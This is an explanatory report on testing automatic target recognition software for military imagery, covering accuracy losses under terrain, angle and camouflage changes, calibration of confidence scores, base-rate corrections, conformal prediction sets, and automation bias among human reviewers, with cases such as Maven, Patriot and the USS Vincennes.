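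Manson has since published lower figures. She told The Wire China that models that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or less in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, puts their earlier accuracy in Afghanistan at 70%. Manson said that in Ukraine the software could not recognize objects in snow or tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Scores began to recover after the military collected satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had suppliers retrain the models. Manson said the recovery took time but did not say how large it was.

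Manson's figures appeared after Bloomberg's, but her Ukraine figures describe the early part of the 2022 invasion, so they are not more recent measurements. She also told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to judge its models partly because it had no human baseline. In 2023 the military began a large effort to train models on images of Chinese ships. Officials later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognize a Chinese destroyer, but Manson reports that accuracy was still disappointing and gives no percentage. None of these accounts gives a score for the models in use in late 2026, which may be much better than the 2024 figures suggest.

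### Camouflage and decoys

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds partly autonomous drones. He told Livingstone in March 2026 that automatic targeting captured "less than half of the targets" because the rest were camouflaged. This is a developer's battlefield estimate, with no published count of trials. It also concerns drones that pick up a target during an attack, which have less time and often poorer cameras than an analyst's detector. Still, it suggests that a test on vehicles parked in the open could overstate wartime performance by a factor of two. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives, where vehicles are not hidden, so a buyer needs separate figures for camouflaged and exposed vehicles.

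To measure the effect of a camouflage net, testers should film the same vehicles at the same sites with and without it. If the covered vehicles are all in a wood and the uncovered ones are all in a field, nobody can tell whether the net or the trees caused the misses. Testers should also include decoys as non-targets and report false alarms on them separately from false alarms on civilian vehicles.

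### A matrix of conditions

The table below lists what a test of a vehicle detector should vary.

| Condition | Settings to include |
|---|---|
| Viewing angle | Every side of the vehicle; for radar, depression angles less than 15° apart |
| Distance | The nearest, usual and farthest at which the unit will search |
| Time | Afternoon, night, and the crossover periods around dawn and dusk |
| Weather | Clear, haze or fog, rain, snow on the ground |
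| Terrain | Open ground, woodland and town, including places absent from training |
| Vehicle state | Engine on and off, turret turned, equipment added, vehicle damaged |
| Concealment | In the open, under nets, partly behind trees; decoys nearby |
| Sensor | Each sensor that the unit will use |

Nobody can test every combination, so the tester has to choose. Just three settings for each of the eight conditions would give 6,561 combinations, and supporting a claim of 90% detection in each would take about 190,000 targets. For radar, the results above suggest spending most of the money on new terrain and viewing angles and less on radar bands. For a thermal camera, the crossover periods probably deserve priority. Whatever the sensor, the test should include combinations the unit expects to meet often.

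The next table shows invented detection probabilities for a thermal detector in nine combinations.

| | Afternoon | Night | Crossover |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open ground | 96% | 97% | 72% |
| Woodland edge | 90% | 92% | 55% |
| Woodland edge, under nets | 74% | 78% | 30% |

If each cell counts equally, the average is 76%. Suppose the tester instead films 80% of the targets on open ground in the afternoon and at night, because those flights are easiest to arrange, and divides the rest evenly among the other seven cells. The average is then 91%, and the detector appears to meet a 90% requirement. An average is useful only if its weights match the share of targets the unit expects to meet in each condition.

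The worst cell shows how badly the detector can do in conditions the unit might face. Here it misses seven in ten targets under nets at dusk, and an enemy who discovers this can choose to move then. ATRNet-STAR provides a real example, in which SARATR-X scored 19.5% across the three new kinds of terrain but 2.7% in the wood, about what random guessing among 40 types would achieve. The wood supplied only 5% of the test images, so it hardly affected the average. Another classifier, HDANet, scored 27.6% in the wood.

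A cell can also score worst by chance. If a detector has a 90% chance of finding each target in every condition, and the tester uses 30 targets in each of 12 cells, there is about a 60% chance that at least one cell will show 80% or less. The tester should therefore repeat the worst cell with new targets, their number fixed in advance, and publish both results. If the score is still low, the detector may still be worth having where analysts alone do worse, provided that the analysts know it will miss most of the hidden tanks and keep searching.

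The same table is needed for false alarms, because the conditions that cause the most false alarms may differ from those that cause the most missed targets. A detector that misses tanks in woodland might report hundreds of parked lorries in a town as targets.

### How much the remedies help

| Remedy | Measured effect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the background | 22.8% to 30.8% | ATRNet-STAR, new terrain |
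| Pretraining on radar instead of photographs | 15.8% to 19.5% | ATRNet-STAR, new terrain |
| Pretraining on radar instead of photographs | 70.7% to 89.2% | ATRNet-STAR, new radar band |
| Three training angles instead of one, same number of images | 57.9% to 56.3% | ATRNet-STAR, nearest training angle 15° away |
| A second simulator | 86.4% to 87.9% | Real MSTAR images |
| Several simulated ground surfaces instead of one | About 4 points | Simulated images with unfamiliar ground |
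| Retraining on local images | From 10–30% to an unpublished figure | Maven in Ukraine |

More varied training data helps when it covers the conditions of use, but may not otherwise. Shaya found that including images from an angle far from the test angle could lower a network's score. A network trained at 30° scored 71% at 45°, but only 64% when he replaced half of its training images with images taken at 15°. He kept the total number of images fixed, so a developer who adds images at new angles without removing others might see a gain.

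Large pretrained models are the most popular remedy. Pretraining on radar images greatly improved results when the band or polarization changed, but only slightly when the terrain did. In Shaya's less favourable comparison, the radar-pretrained SARATR-X scored 16.8% in new terrain, against 22.8% for a network pretrained on photographs. SARATR-X scored higher than that network when only the background was visible. Liu and colleagues found that SARATR-X did better than the same network in new terrain, so the ranking probably depends on how the developer trains them. In both sets of results, each network was wrong about four times in five in new terrain.

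Adaptation, which means retraining on images from the new place, addresses the cause directly but takes time. *Point, click, destroy* gives 10,000 labelled images as a typical requirement for one model, and a force most needs good detection in the first days of a war, before it has collected them. Simulation may shorten the wait. Camus and colleagues generated 21,600 radar images in about seven minutes on one graphics card, and training a model took a few hours. Someone still has to test the retrained model on real local images, because the old results no longer apply to it.

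A second sensor could help more than any of these, but Liu and colleagues and Shaya tested radar alone, so their results do not show how much a camera would add. Suppose a radar detector and a thermal detector each find 70% of targets. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 9% of targets, so accepting reports from either sensor gives 91% detection. If the same nets and trees hide targets from both sensors, the combined figure may stay close to 70%. Accepting reports from either sensor also brings in both sets of false alarms. Requiring the two to agree would remove many of those, but with unrelated misses it would cut detection to 49%. Testers can measure how much the misses overlap by flying both sensors over the same hidden vehicles at the same time and counting the targets that both miss.

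When no remedy closes the gap, the unit can limit where it relies on the software. For radar, Shaya proposes that the system calculate the depression angle from the aircraft's position and compare it with the nearest angle in the training images of each candidate vehicle. If the difference is large, the system would refer the object to an analyst without suggesting a name. This rule works with the existing network and requires only a record of the angles at which the developer collected images of each vehicle.

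## Checking the system's confidence scores

Under Shaya's rule, the viewing angle determines when an analyst should take over. Many detectors also attach a confidence score to each detection, and an operator who sees "92%" beside a box will read it as a 92% chance that the detection is correct. This reading is safe only if a tester has checked the scores against actual results under similar conditions.

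A typical classifier calculates one raw output per class, and a function called softmax turns these outputs into positive numbers that add up to 100%. Raw outputs of 4, 1 and 1 for tank, armoured personnel carrier and self-propelled gun become about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. Because these percentages only compare the three classes with each other, they still add up to 100% if the object is a combine harvester. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, warns that these numbers are not guaranteed to match the true likelihoods.

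### Comparing stated confidence with results

A detector is calibrated if its reports are correct as often as their scores indicate. For example, about 80% of the reports with a score of 0.8 should be correct (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026). To check this, a tester runs the detector on objects whose identity is known, groups the reports by score and counts the correct ones in each group. The results below are invented.

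| Stated confidence | Average score | Reports | Correct | Observed share correct | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50–70% | 60% | 300 | 165 | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 80% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 15 points |
| 90–100% | 95% | 400 | 280 | 70% | 25 points |

A report marked "92%" belongs to the last group, so its chance of being right is nearer 70%. A reliability diagram plots the share of reports that were correct in each group against the group's average score. The points here lie below the diagonal, which marks perfect calibration, so the detector is overconfident.

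The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the gaps in one number by weighting each group by its share of the reports. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) gives the formula as

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |observed share correct_m − average score_m|,

where n_m is the number of reports in group m and N the total. Here it is 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.4 × 25, or 16 percentage points.

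A low ECE can hide serious errors. Suppose a detector gives every report a score of 75%, and is right 95% of the time on open ground and 55% of the time in woodland. If half the reports come from each, its ECE is zero, although the score is off by 20 points in both places. Testers therefore need to calculate ECE separately for each condition. ECE also covers only the objects that the detector reported, so it doesn't count missed targets.

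The result also depends on what the tester counts as correct. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied a detector that finds people in thermal drone images, where a person is typically about 22 pixels from corner to corner. Of the reports that failed the usual rule of at least 0.5 overlap and had no other person nearby to confuse the match, 84% were correct by a measure based on distance. Their centres were typically 4.5 pixels off, so an operator would still have found the person. When the researchers trained the detector to match its scores to the overlap rule, its calibration error rose.

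Zhang and Su also found that the score depends partly on the surroundings. They took people who barely stood out in their original images and pasted them, unaltered, into scenes where people normally stand out well. The detector's confidence rose by about 0.15 on average, after allowing for the effect of pasting. The reverse swap lowered it by about 0.11. These averages come from only 44 and 36 pasted people, but a unit that moves to new terrain should expect its scores to change even if the targets do not.

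### The Air Force test with 90% confidence and 25% accuracy

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recognition program whose confidence far exceeded its accuracy. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

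If the average score was 0.90, the ECE was at least 65 points. But Simpson's words could also mean that 90% of the answers scored above some level that the Air Force called confident. His account omits the program's name, the type of sensor, the number of images and the definition of a correct answer. It also gives no figures for the original conditions, in which the program had performed well, so outsiders cannot tell whether its scores were ever calibrated. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so any of them could have caused the drop. Judging by Shaya's radar results, the angle alone might have been enough. Military Times later wrote that the 25% came from "real conditions", but Defense One described a test.

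Controlled experiments find that calibration gets worse under domain shift, when images differ from the training data. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network trained on two collections of digit images had a calibration error of 1.5% on similar images and 16.2% on a third collection.

Engineers often correct confidence scores by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax step. With two classes and a constant of 2, a score of 90% becomes 75%. Engineers need labelled images from the place of use to choose the constant, because a value that works for earlier images may not work for new ones. Some errors are too large for this method to correct. With two classes, no constant can turn 90% into 25%, because dividing both outputs by the same positive number never changes which is larger.

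### Correcting the score when targets are rarer

Scores can mislead even when every object looks as it did in training, because developers often train on a much higher share of targets than a unit will meet. Suppose a model is trained on half targets and half other objects, and its scores are calibrated for that mix. If it gives an object a score of 0.90, the odds that the object is a target are 0.90 to 0.10, or 9 to 1, in that mix. Targets and other objects were equally common in training, so these odds come entirely from the image, which is nine times as likely to appear when the object is a target as when it is not.

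In the field, one object in 100 is a target, so the odds before anyone looks at the image are 1 to 99. Multiplying the two gives

(9/1) × (1/99) = 9/99 = 1/11.

Odds of 1 to 11 mean one chance in 12, or about 8%. For any score s, training base rate b_train and field base rate b_field,

field odds = s/(1 − s) × [b_field/(1 − b_field)] / [b_train/(1 − b_train)].

| Score from the half-and-half model | If 1 object in 100 is a target | If 1 in 1,000 is a target |
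|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.92 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

The correction works only if targets and other objects each look the same as they did in training. If the other objects in training were mostly rocks and houses, and the new area is full of buses, the image is no longer 9-to-1 evidence for a target.

The staff also have to estimate the base rate. If analysts check 1,000 randomly chosen objects and find 10 targets, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected probability for a score of 0.90 could then be from 4% to 14%. That range is imprecise, but it is far closer to the truth than the uncorrected 90%.

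### Letting the software decline to answer

With a reject option, the software refers an object to an analyst when its best label is not probable enough. *When in Doubt, Summon the Titans* (2021) gives the rule for the cut-off. If a referral is c times as bad as a wrong answer, the software should answer only when the probability of its best label is above 1 − c. For example, if a referral is a tenth as bad as a wrong answer, the cut-off is 90%.

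This rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. If the scores in the Air Force test clustered around 90%, a cut-off of 80% would have let most of the wrong answers through. Testers can instead use labelled images to choose the cut-off, following a procedure described in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025). The procedure guarantees, with a probability they choose, that the answers above the cut-off reach a required accuracy. This guarantee also assumes that later images resemble the labelled ones.

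A low confidence score usually means that an object resembles two known classes. The score may not reveal an object of an unknown type, which *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) treats as a separate problem, novelty. To detect unfamiliar objects, engineers often measure how far the network's internal description of an image is from its descriptions of the training images.

*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. The study left one ship type out of training and measured how well each method distinguished it from the other two. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

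| Type left out | Image resolution | Softmax confidence | Variation between repeated runs | Distance from the nearest known class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cargo | 1.5 m | 63 | 52 | 60 |
| Fishing | 1.5 m | 42 | 49 | 66 |
| Tanker | 1.5 m | 43 | 50 | 88 |
| Cargo | 20 m | 46 | 50 | 58 |
| Fishing | 20 m | 75 | 52 | 83 |
| Tanker | 20 m | 58 | 52 | 48 |

Softmax scores below 50 mean that the classifier tended to be more confident about the unknown ships than about the known ones. Distance measures usually did best, but they scored 88 for tankers in one dataset and 48 in the other. Even these figures overstate what a buyer can expect, because each is the best result from six pretrained models and a buyer has to choose one in advance. The distance measures were also poor at detecting when the classifier confused one known type of ship with another, so a system that uses them needs another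 check for those errors.

Unfamiliar images are not always hard to classify. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, a 2025 study from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicles, with heavy noise added. They set a distance cut-off that would flag 1% of such images as unfamiliar, then examined four networks closely.

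| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar elevation angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, elevation angle about 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |

At 30°, the network that flagged the most images was also the most accurate, although this test had only 114 images of two vehicle types. The flags were more useful on real images from the familiar angles, where the networks correctly classified 76–92% of the unflagged images and 52–78% of the flagged ones. A flag is therefore a good reason for an analyst to look again, but it does not measure the chance of error. The 1% setting limits how often the software flags familiar images, but it does not guarantee how many unfamiliar ones the software will flag.

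### Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose a tester wants sets that contain the right label at least 90% of the time, and has 99 labelled images that the developer did not use in training. The tester notes the probability the network gave to the correct label of each image, ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th. If the 90th probability is 0.15, the software will list every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For an object scored as 55% tank, 30% armoured personnel carrier, 10% lorry and 5% bus, it reports "tank or armoured personnel carrier".

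The method works even if the scores are badly calibrated, though the sets may then be too large to be useful. It requires the labelled images and the later ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Domain shift violates this assumption. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, the sets from five models were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of patients. They did so for 80–98% of patients from the original source, but for only 21–25% of a different group.

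A change in the mix of objects can also break the guarantee, because the guarantee applies only to the average over all objects. If tanks made up 5% of the labelled images, the sets could omit the right label for every tank and still be right 95% of the time. In a region with more tanks, they would be right less often. Mehrtens and colleagues restored the guarantee on tissue images from new clinics by recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from those clinics. A military unit would likewise need labelled local images, with enough of each class to check the classes separately.

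*Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) tested a version of conformal prediction designed for varied sources on satellite images of 62 kinds of site. The method gives a set of possible labels for each image, and these sets contained the right label 88.6% of the time, against a target of 90%. They did less well in Asia and Europe than in Africa, the Americas and Oceania, and the median set had about seven labels. The test images came from the same five regions as the calibration images, which made the test easier than one in a new part of the world. On the same collection, *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that standard sets could contain the right label more than 90% of the time overall and still fall short of 90% in the worst case.

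Conformal prediction is least useful when the only labels are "target" and "not a target". Mehrtens and colleagues point out that software could meet a 90% guarantee by answering "either" for 90% of objects and giving a single wrong label for the other 10%, so that every definite answer is wrong. The guarantee may also exclude objects the detector missed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that some methods cover only detections that match a real object. Other methods limit the share of missed objects, but they too assume exchangeable images.

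### A score, a category or nothing

The system should display a confidence percentage only if testers have checked it under similar conditions and corrected it for the local base rate. It also helps to show how much evidence supports the percentage. "36 of 40 similar reports were correct" is more useful than "90%" because the analyst can see that the sample is small. With only 40 reports, the true rate could be anywhere from 76% to 97%. The label should also state that the percentage applies to the type of object, not to whether the object is a lawful target.

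Even if nobody has checked the percentages locally, the scores may still rank likely targets above unlikely ones. Categories such as "review first" and "review later" keep that ranking without suggesting a probability. "High confidence" would be a poor label, because an analyst would probably read it much like "92%", but a tester would have no number to prove wrong.

If the unit is working outside the tested conditions, the ranking may be unreliable too, and the safer display is a plain box marked "not tested in these conditions". Some analysts will object that this hides information they could use to decide where to look first. Their objection is reasonable if the ranking still works, which a small local test can check. Learning how each kind of display changes people's decisions requires separate experiments with operators. Whatever appears on the screen, the system should store the raw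 score with every report, because testers need it to check calibration later.

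## Testing the operator and the detector together

An analyst can correct many of a detector's errors or pass most of them on. In the launcher example, the software reported 180 launchers and about 1,000 other objects, so 15% of its reports were correct. If a reviewer keeps 95% of the true reports and accepts 10% of the false ones, the reviewed list contains 171 launchers and 100 other objects, and precision rises to 63%. If the reviewer instead accepts half of the false reports, the list contains 500 other objects and precision rises to only about 25%. The software is the same in both cases, so testing it alone would not show which list the staff would receive.

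This reviewer also mistakenly rejected nine launchers, and the 20 that the software never reported will stay missing unless someone searches outside the boxes it drew.

### Errors of commission and omission

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides mistakes caused by automation bias into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, for example by accepting a box the software drew around a tractor. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example by passing over a plainly visible tank that has no box.

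Over-reliance means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability justifies, and under-reliance means giving it less. A single mistake proves neither, because an analyst who sensibly trusts an aid that is right 95% of the time will still sometimes accept its errors. Testers therefore need a benchmark for how much reliance is right.

Canadian researchers worked out a way to test people together with a device that helps infantry avoid shooting their own side. A unit on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the figure ahead may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarizes the experiments by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands on simulated versions of this device. The researchers described each participant's decisions by two quantities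 from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well the person tells enemies from friends, and response bias is how readily the person fires when unsure.

The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. The reviewer who keeps 95% of true reports and 10% of false ones has a d′ of about 2.9. A more cautious reviewer with the same d′ might keep 73% of the true reports and 1% of the false ones, which would leave 131 launchers and 10 other objects on the list. The reviewer who accepts half of the false reports has a d′ of only 1.6. That person is not merely more lenient but worse at telling launchers from other things, perhaps through not looking closely.

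The best response bias depends on how reliable the device is. Suppose half of the figures a soldier meets are enemies and the rest are friends. If friendly transponders answer 90% of the time, a figure that doesn't answer has a 91% chance of being an enemy. If they answer only 60% of the time, the chance is 71%. A soldier who fires equally readily in both cases is relying too much on the worse device or too little on the better one. Wang and colleagues could tell over-reliance from under-reliance by comparing each participant's actual bias with the calculated best one. Civilians don't carry transponders either, so their presence changes the best bias again.

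### Why reviewers accept wrong reports and overlook unmarked targets

The simplest cause is lack of time. In the launcher example, staff need 20 hours to review the 1,180 reports. If they have only two hours, each report gets about six seconds. A reviewer can then check only the objects that look doubtful at a glance, so convincing false alarms go unchecked. Reviewers of Israel's Lavender system reportedly had only seconds per person, though this is disputed.

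A highly accurate detector can make operators check its output less carefully. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. After hundreds of correct detections, checking the next one feels like wasted effort. Experience does not necessarily protect against automation bias, as *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

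Expectations also affect people searching without an aid. Silk (1995), in *A Model of False Alarms in Target Acquisition by Human Observers*, analysed US Army tests in which people searched thermal images for vehicles. In one test, about 85% of the images contained exactly one target. Silk looked at 70 of those images, which showed ten backgrounds in seven versions each, with only the target's pixels differing between versions. When the alterations made the target harder to see, the 36 observers missed it more often and also reported more false targets in the identical terrain around it. They had learned to expect one vehicle in each picture, and when they couldn't find it they picked something else.

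In the Army's other tests, most images held between three and seven targets, and false alarms rose with clutter in the scene. That relationship did not hold in the one-target test. Silk concluded that the observer's state of mind affected false alarms much more strongly than clutter did, although this was not true of detection probability. He also found that observers differed far more in how cautious they were than in how well they could tell vehicles from background. Two equally skilled analysts may therefore produce very different lists from the same boxes.

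A Canadian experiment by Bryant with 28 army reservists gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was hostile. Warning them of a general threat beforehand made them slightly more likely to mistake a friend or a neutral for an enemy, but not significantly better at recognizing real enemies. A box on a screen may work like a warning about one spot, since an analyst who looks there already expects a vehicle.

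Rare targets create the opposite expectation. At the launcher example's lowest threshold, 98% of reports are wrong, and a reviewer who has just rejected 60 in a row may reject a real launcher out of habit. False alarms also damage trust. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had people search photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with an automated aid. Participants initially expected the aid to be reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers explained why it might err. This fits Ratches's observation that operators in ground combat switch off an aid that raises too many false alarms.

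A reviewer is also a weaker check when the only evidence is the image that the software misclassified. Suppose a second reviewer, as good as the first, examines the 171 launchers and 100 other objects that the first one kept. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second reviewer removes 90 of the 100 false reports and precision rises to 94%. If both look at the same blurred image of a covered lorry, they may well make the same mistake, and precision could stay near 63%. An image from another angle or sensor might help more than a second reviewer.

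Finally, boxes are meant to direct attention, which can lead analysts to miss targets outside them. Suppose the software misses 20 launchers. If analysts would have found 10 of them without the software, but find only 4 with it because they look mainly inside the boxes, the software has caused six misses that a count of its false alarms would not include.

### Experiments with aircraft, cameras and rifles

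The largest experiment on advice of this kind, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Each person learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as the shape of the tail, practised five times, and then identified ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. After answering, most received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

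People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. In the harder rounds, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice. These figures don't measure over-reliance directly, because they include switches from a wrong answer to a right one. In the hardest rounds, one of the three features was also completely hidden, so relying on the advice could make sense.

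In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results below come from the easier rounds with AI advice, where everyone could check the answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
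| Followed wrong advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the more useful measure of automation bias because it covers only the rounds in which the advice was wrong. Even in those rounds, cadets followed the advice less than half as often as civilians.

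The last row probably exaggerates how serious the under-reliance was. Kahn and colleagues treat the result as evidence of "algorithm aversion", but the percentages seem to count every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet had answered correctly, received advice that agreed and left the answer alone. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of nine conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the percentages rest on 516. Kahn and colleagues themselves warn that the measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

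The experiment could not test for errors of omission, because people who received no advice had no second chance to answer. The comparison group took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Still, this is rare evidence from future officers, and it suggests figures from the general public may overstate how readily soldiers follow a bad recommendation.

Trials in Australia came closer to what a targeting detector does. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) report testing 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024. Each officer acted as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a reconnaissance team and watched 12 short films in which a stranger appeared and produced an object. In one series the object was a rifle or a camera, and in the other it was a gun or a phone. The gunner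 had to shoot or hold fire. Some films carried a correct label like those image recognition software produces, some carried a wrong label, and some had no label.

The labels had no significant effect. With clear films, participants chose correctly 79% of the time with correct labels, 78% with none and 76% with wrong ones. When the researchers blurred the films for a second group of 27, the figures were 69%, 67% and 72%. This group made roughly 108 decisions with each kind of label, so the test could easily have missed a difference of ten points. The researchers had also told everyone beforehand that labels could be wrong, which may have made participants more wary of them.

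The object the stranger held mattered far more. In the first series, with a man in military clothing and a wrong label, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% if he held a rifle and 32% if he held a camera. The camera had an unusual shape, and apparently most participants would have shot the man holding it. A correct label should have helped here, but the trial found no sign that it did. Participants also could not tell that they needed help, since they remained very confident even when they were wrong.

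Trials with trained soldiers tend to be small. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve soldiers decided whether to fire at friendly and threatening targets while the researchers varied visibility and the reliability of an identification device on the rifle. A trial this small could detect only large effects. Neither visibility nor reliability had a significant effect on the number of threats missed, and the device did not slow the soldiers enough to matter in practice.

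### How reliable an aid has to be before it helps

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon combined the results of 20 earlier studies and found that people tended to do worse with an aid that was less than about 70% reliable than with no aid. Engineers often quote this as a general rule. A simple calculation shows why such a limit exists and why it can't be the same for every task.

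Suppose that analysts working alone find 75% of the launchers that the software would mark, and 50% of those it would miss, which tend to be harder to see. With the software, they find 95% of the marked launchers but only 20% of the unmarked ones. If m is the share of launchers that the software marks, it helps them find more when

0.95m + 0.20(1 − m) > 0.75m + 0.50(1 − m),

which means when m is greater than 0.6. The limit comes from the analysts' neglect of unmarked ground. If they kept finding half of the unmarked launchers, any detector would increase the number they found. If they neglected unmarked ground completely, m would have to exceed about 0.71.

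*Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* reports experiments in which the reliability an aid needed depended on features of the task and varied substantially with the outcome measured. An aid could therefore be reliable enough for finding vehicles but not for identifying them. The task features affected people's performance much more than their trust or sense of workload, so users may not notice that an aid is making them perform worse. Testers need to count operators' errors even when operators say they like the software.

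### Patriot and Aegis

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's radar and software had classified friendly aircraft as threats. In a third incident, the crew of an American fighter mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that a chain of human and machine failures had caused these incidents. The Army preferred to run Patriot in its automatic mode because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time for discussion, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default. But the board judged the displays, software and procedures unsuited to the mission. Critics also faulted crew training for relying on rote drills. Kahn and colleagues conclude in the CSET paper that the crews had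 become biased towards firing early and trusting the system.

In some of the incidents, Patriot was running in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the software's recommendation, as that mode requires. One researcher later wrote that such a system, when operated by poorly trained staff, is "de facto a fully automated system".

The Navy's Aegis system has much the same choice of modes, from manual identification to firing without human action. Even so, several qualified sailors work on identifying a radar contact, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment that queries an aircraft's transponder might be faulty. It also told them that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so a missing reply was to be treated as evidence of hostility, as with the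 rifle-mounted laser.

In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to CSET, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and had received warnings of an attack, overrode that identification and reported a descending military aircraft. This was the opposite of the Patriot crews' error, which was to accept a wrong answer from the machine.

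These cases show that "a human makes the decision" can describe very different arrangements. They also show that a test in which the machine is always wrong when it disagrees with the operator would catch the Patriot error but miss the one made aboard the *Vincennes*. They do not establish which service has the safer policy, because the two systems faced different threats in different wars and nobody has published how many aircraft each tracked without incident.

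### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported measure is telling people how reliable the aid is. Bryant reports that participants in the rifle experiments had difficulty estimating the device's reliability from experience, and that telling them the true figure led to appropriate trust and reliance. A later experiment compared ways of showing the figure. A symbol that faded as reliability fell helped participants tell friend from foe, and they relied on the device more appropriately when its reliability and its answer appeared together instead of in separate places. Bryant does not give the size of these effects.

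A stated reliability figure must be true, because people respond to the claim whether or not it is accurate. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested, against 4.6% when they did not. The researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. They take the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets did respond reasonably to what they had been told, but a supplier's exaggeration would have influenced them just as much. Among the 9,000 members of the public, the same description raised switching after AI advice by only 1.7 points.

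Having analysts judge an object before they see the machine's answer is sensible, but there is little direct evidence for it. In both aircraft experiments, everyone who received advice had already given an answer, so neither experiment shows what would have happened if they had seen the advice first. A first answer does give the tester a record of what the person thought unaided, but people may defend a judgement once they have made it. An analyst also cannot search a million objects before looking at any of the software's boxes. One compromise is for the software to show the box but hide the label until the analyst has named the vehicle, so that the label cannot influence the identification, although the analyst still relies on the software for detection.

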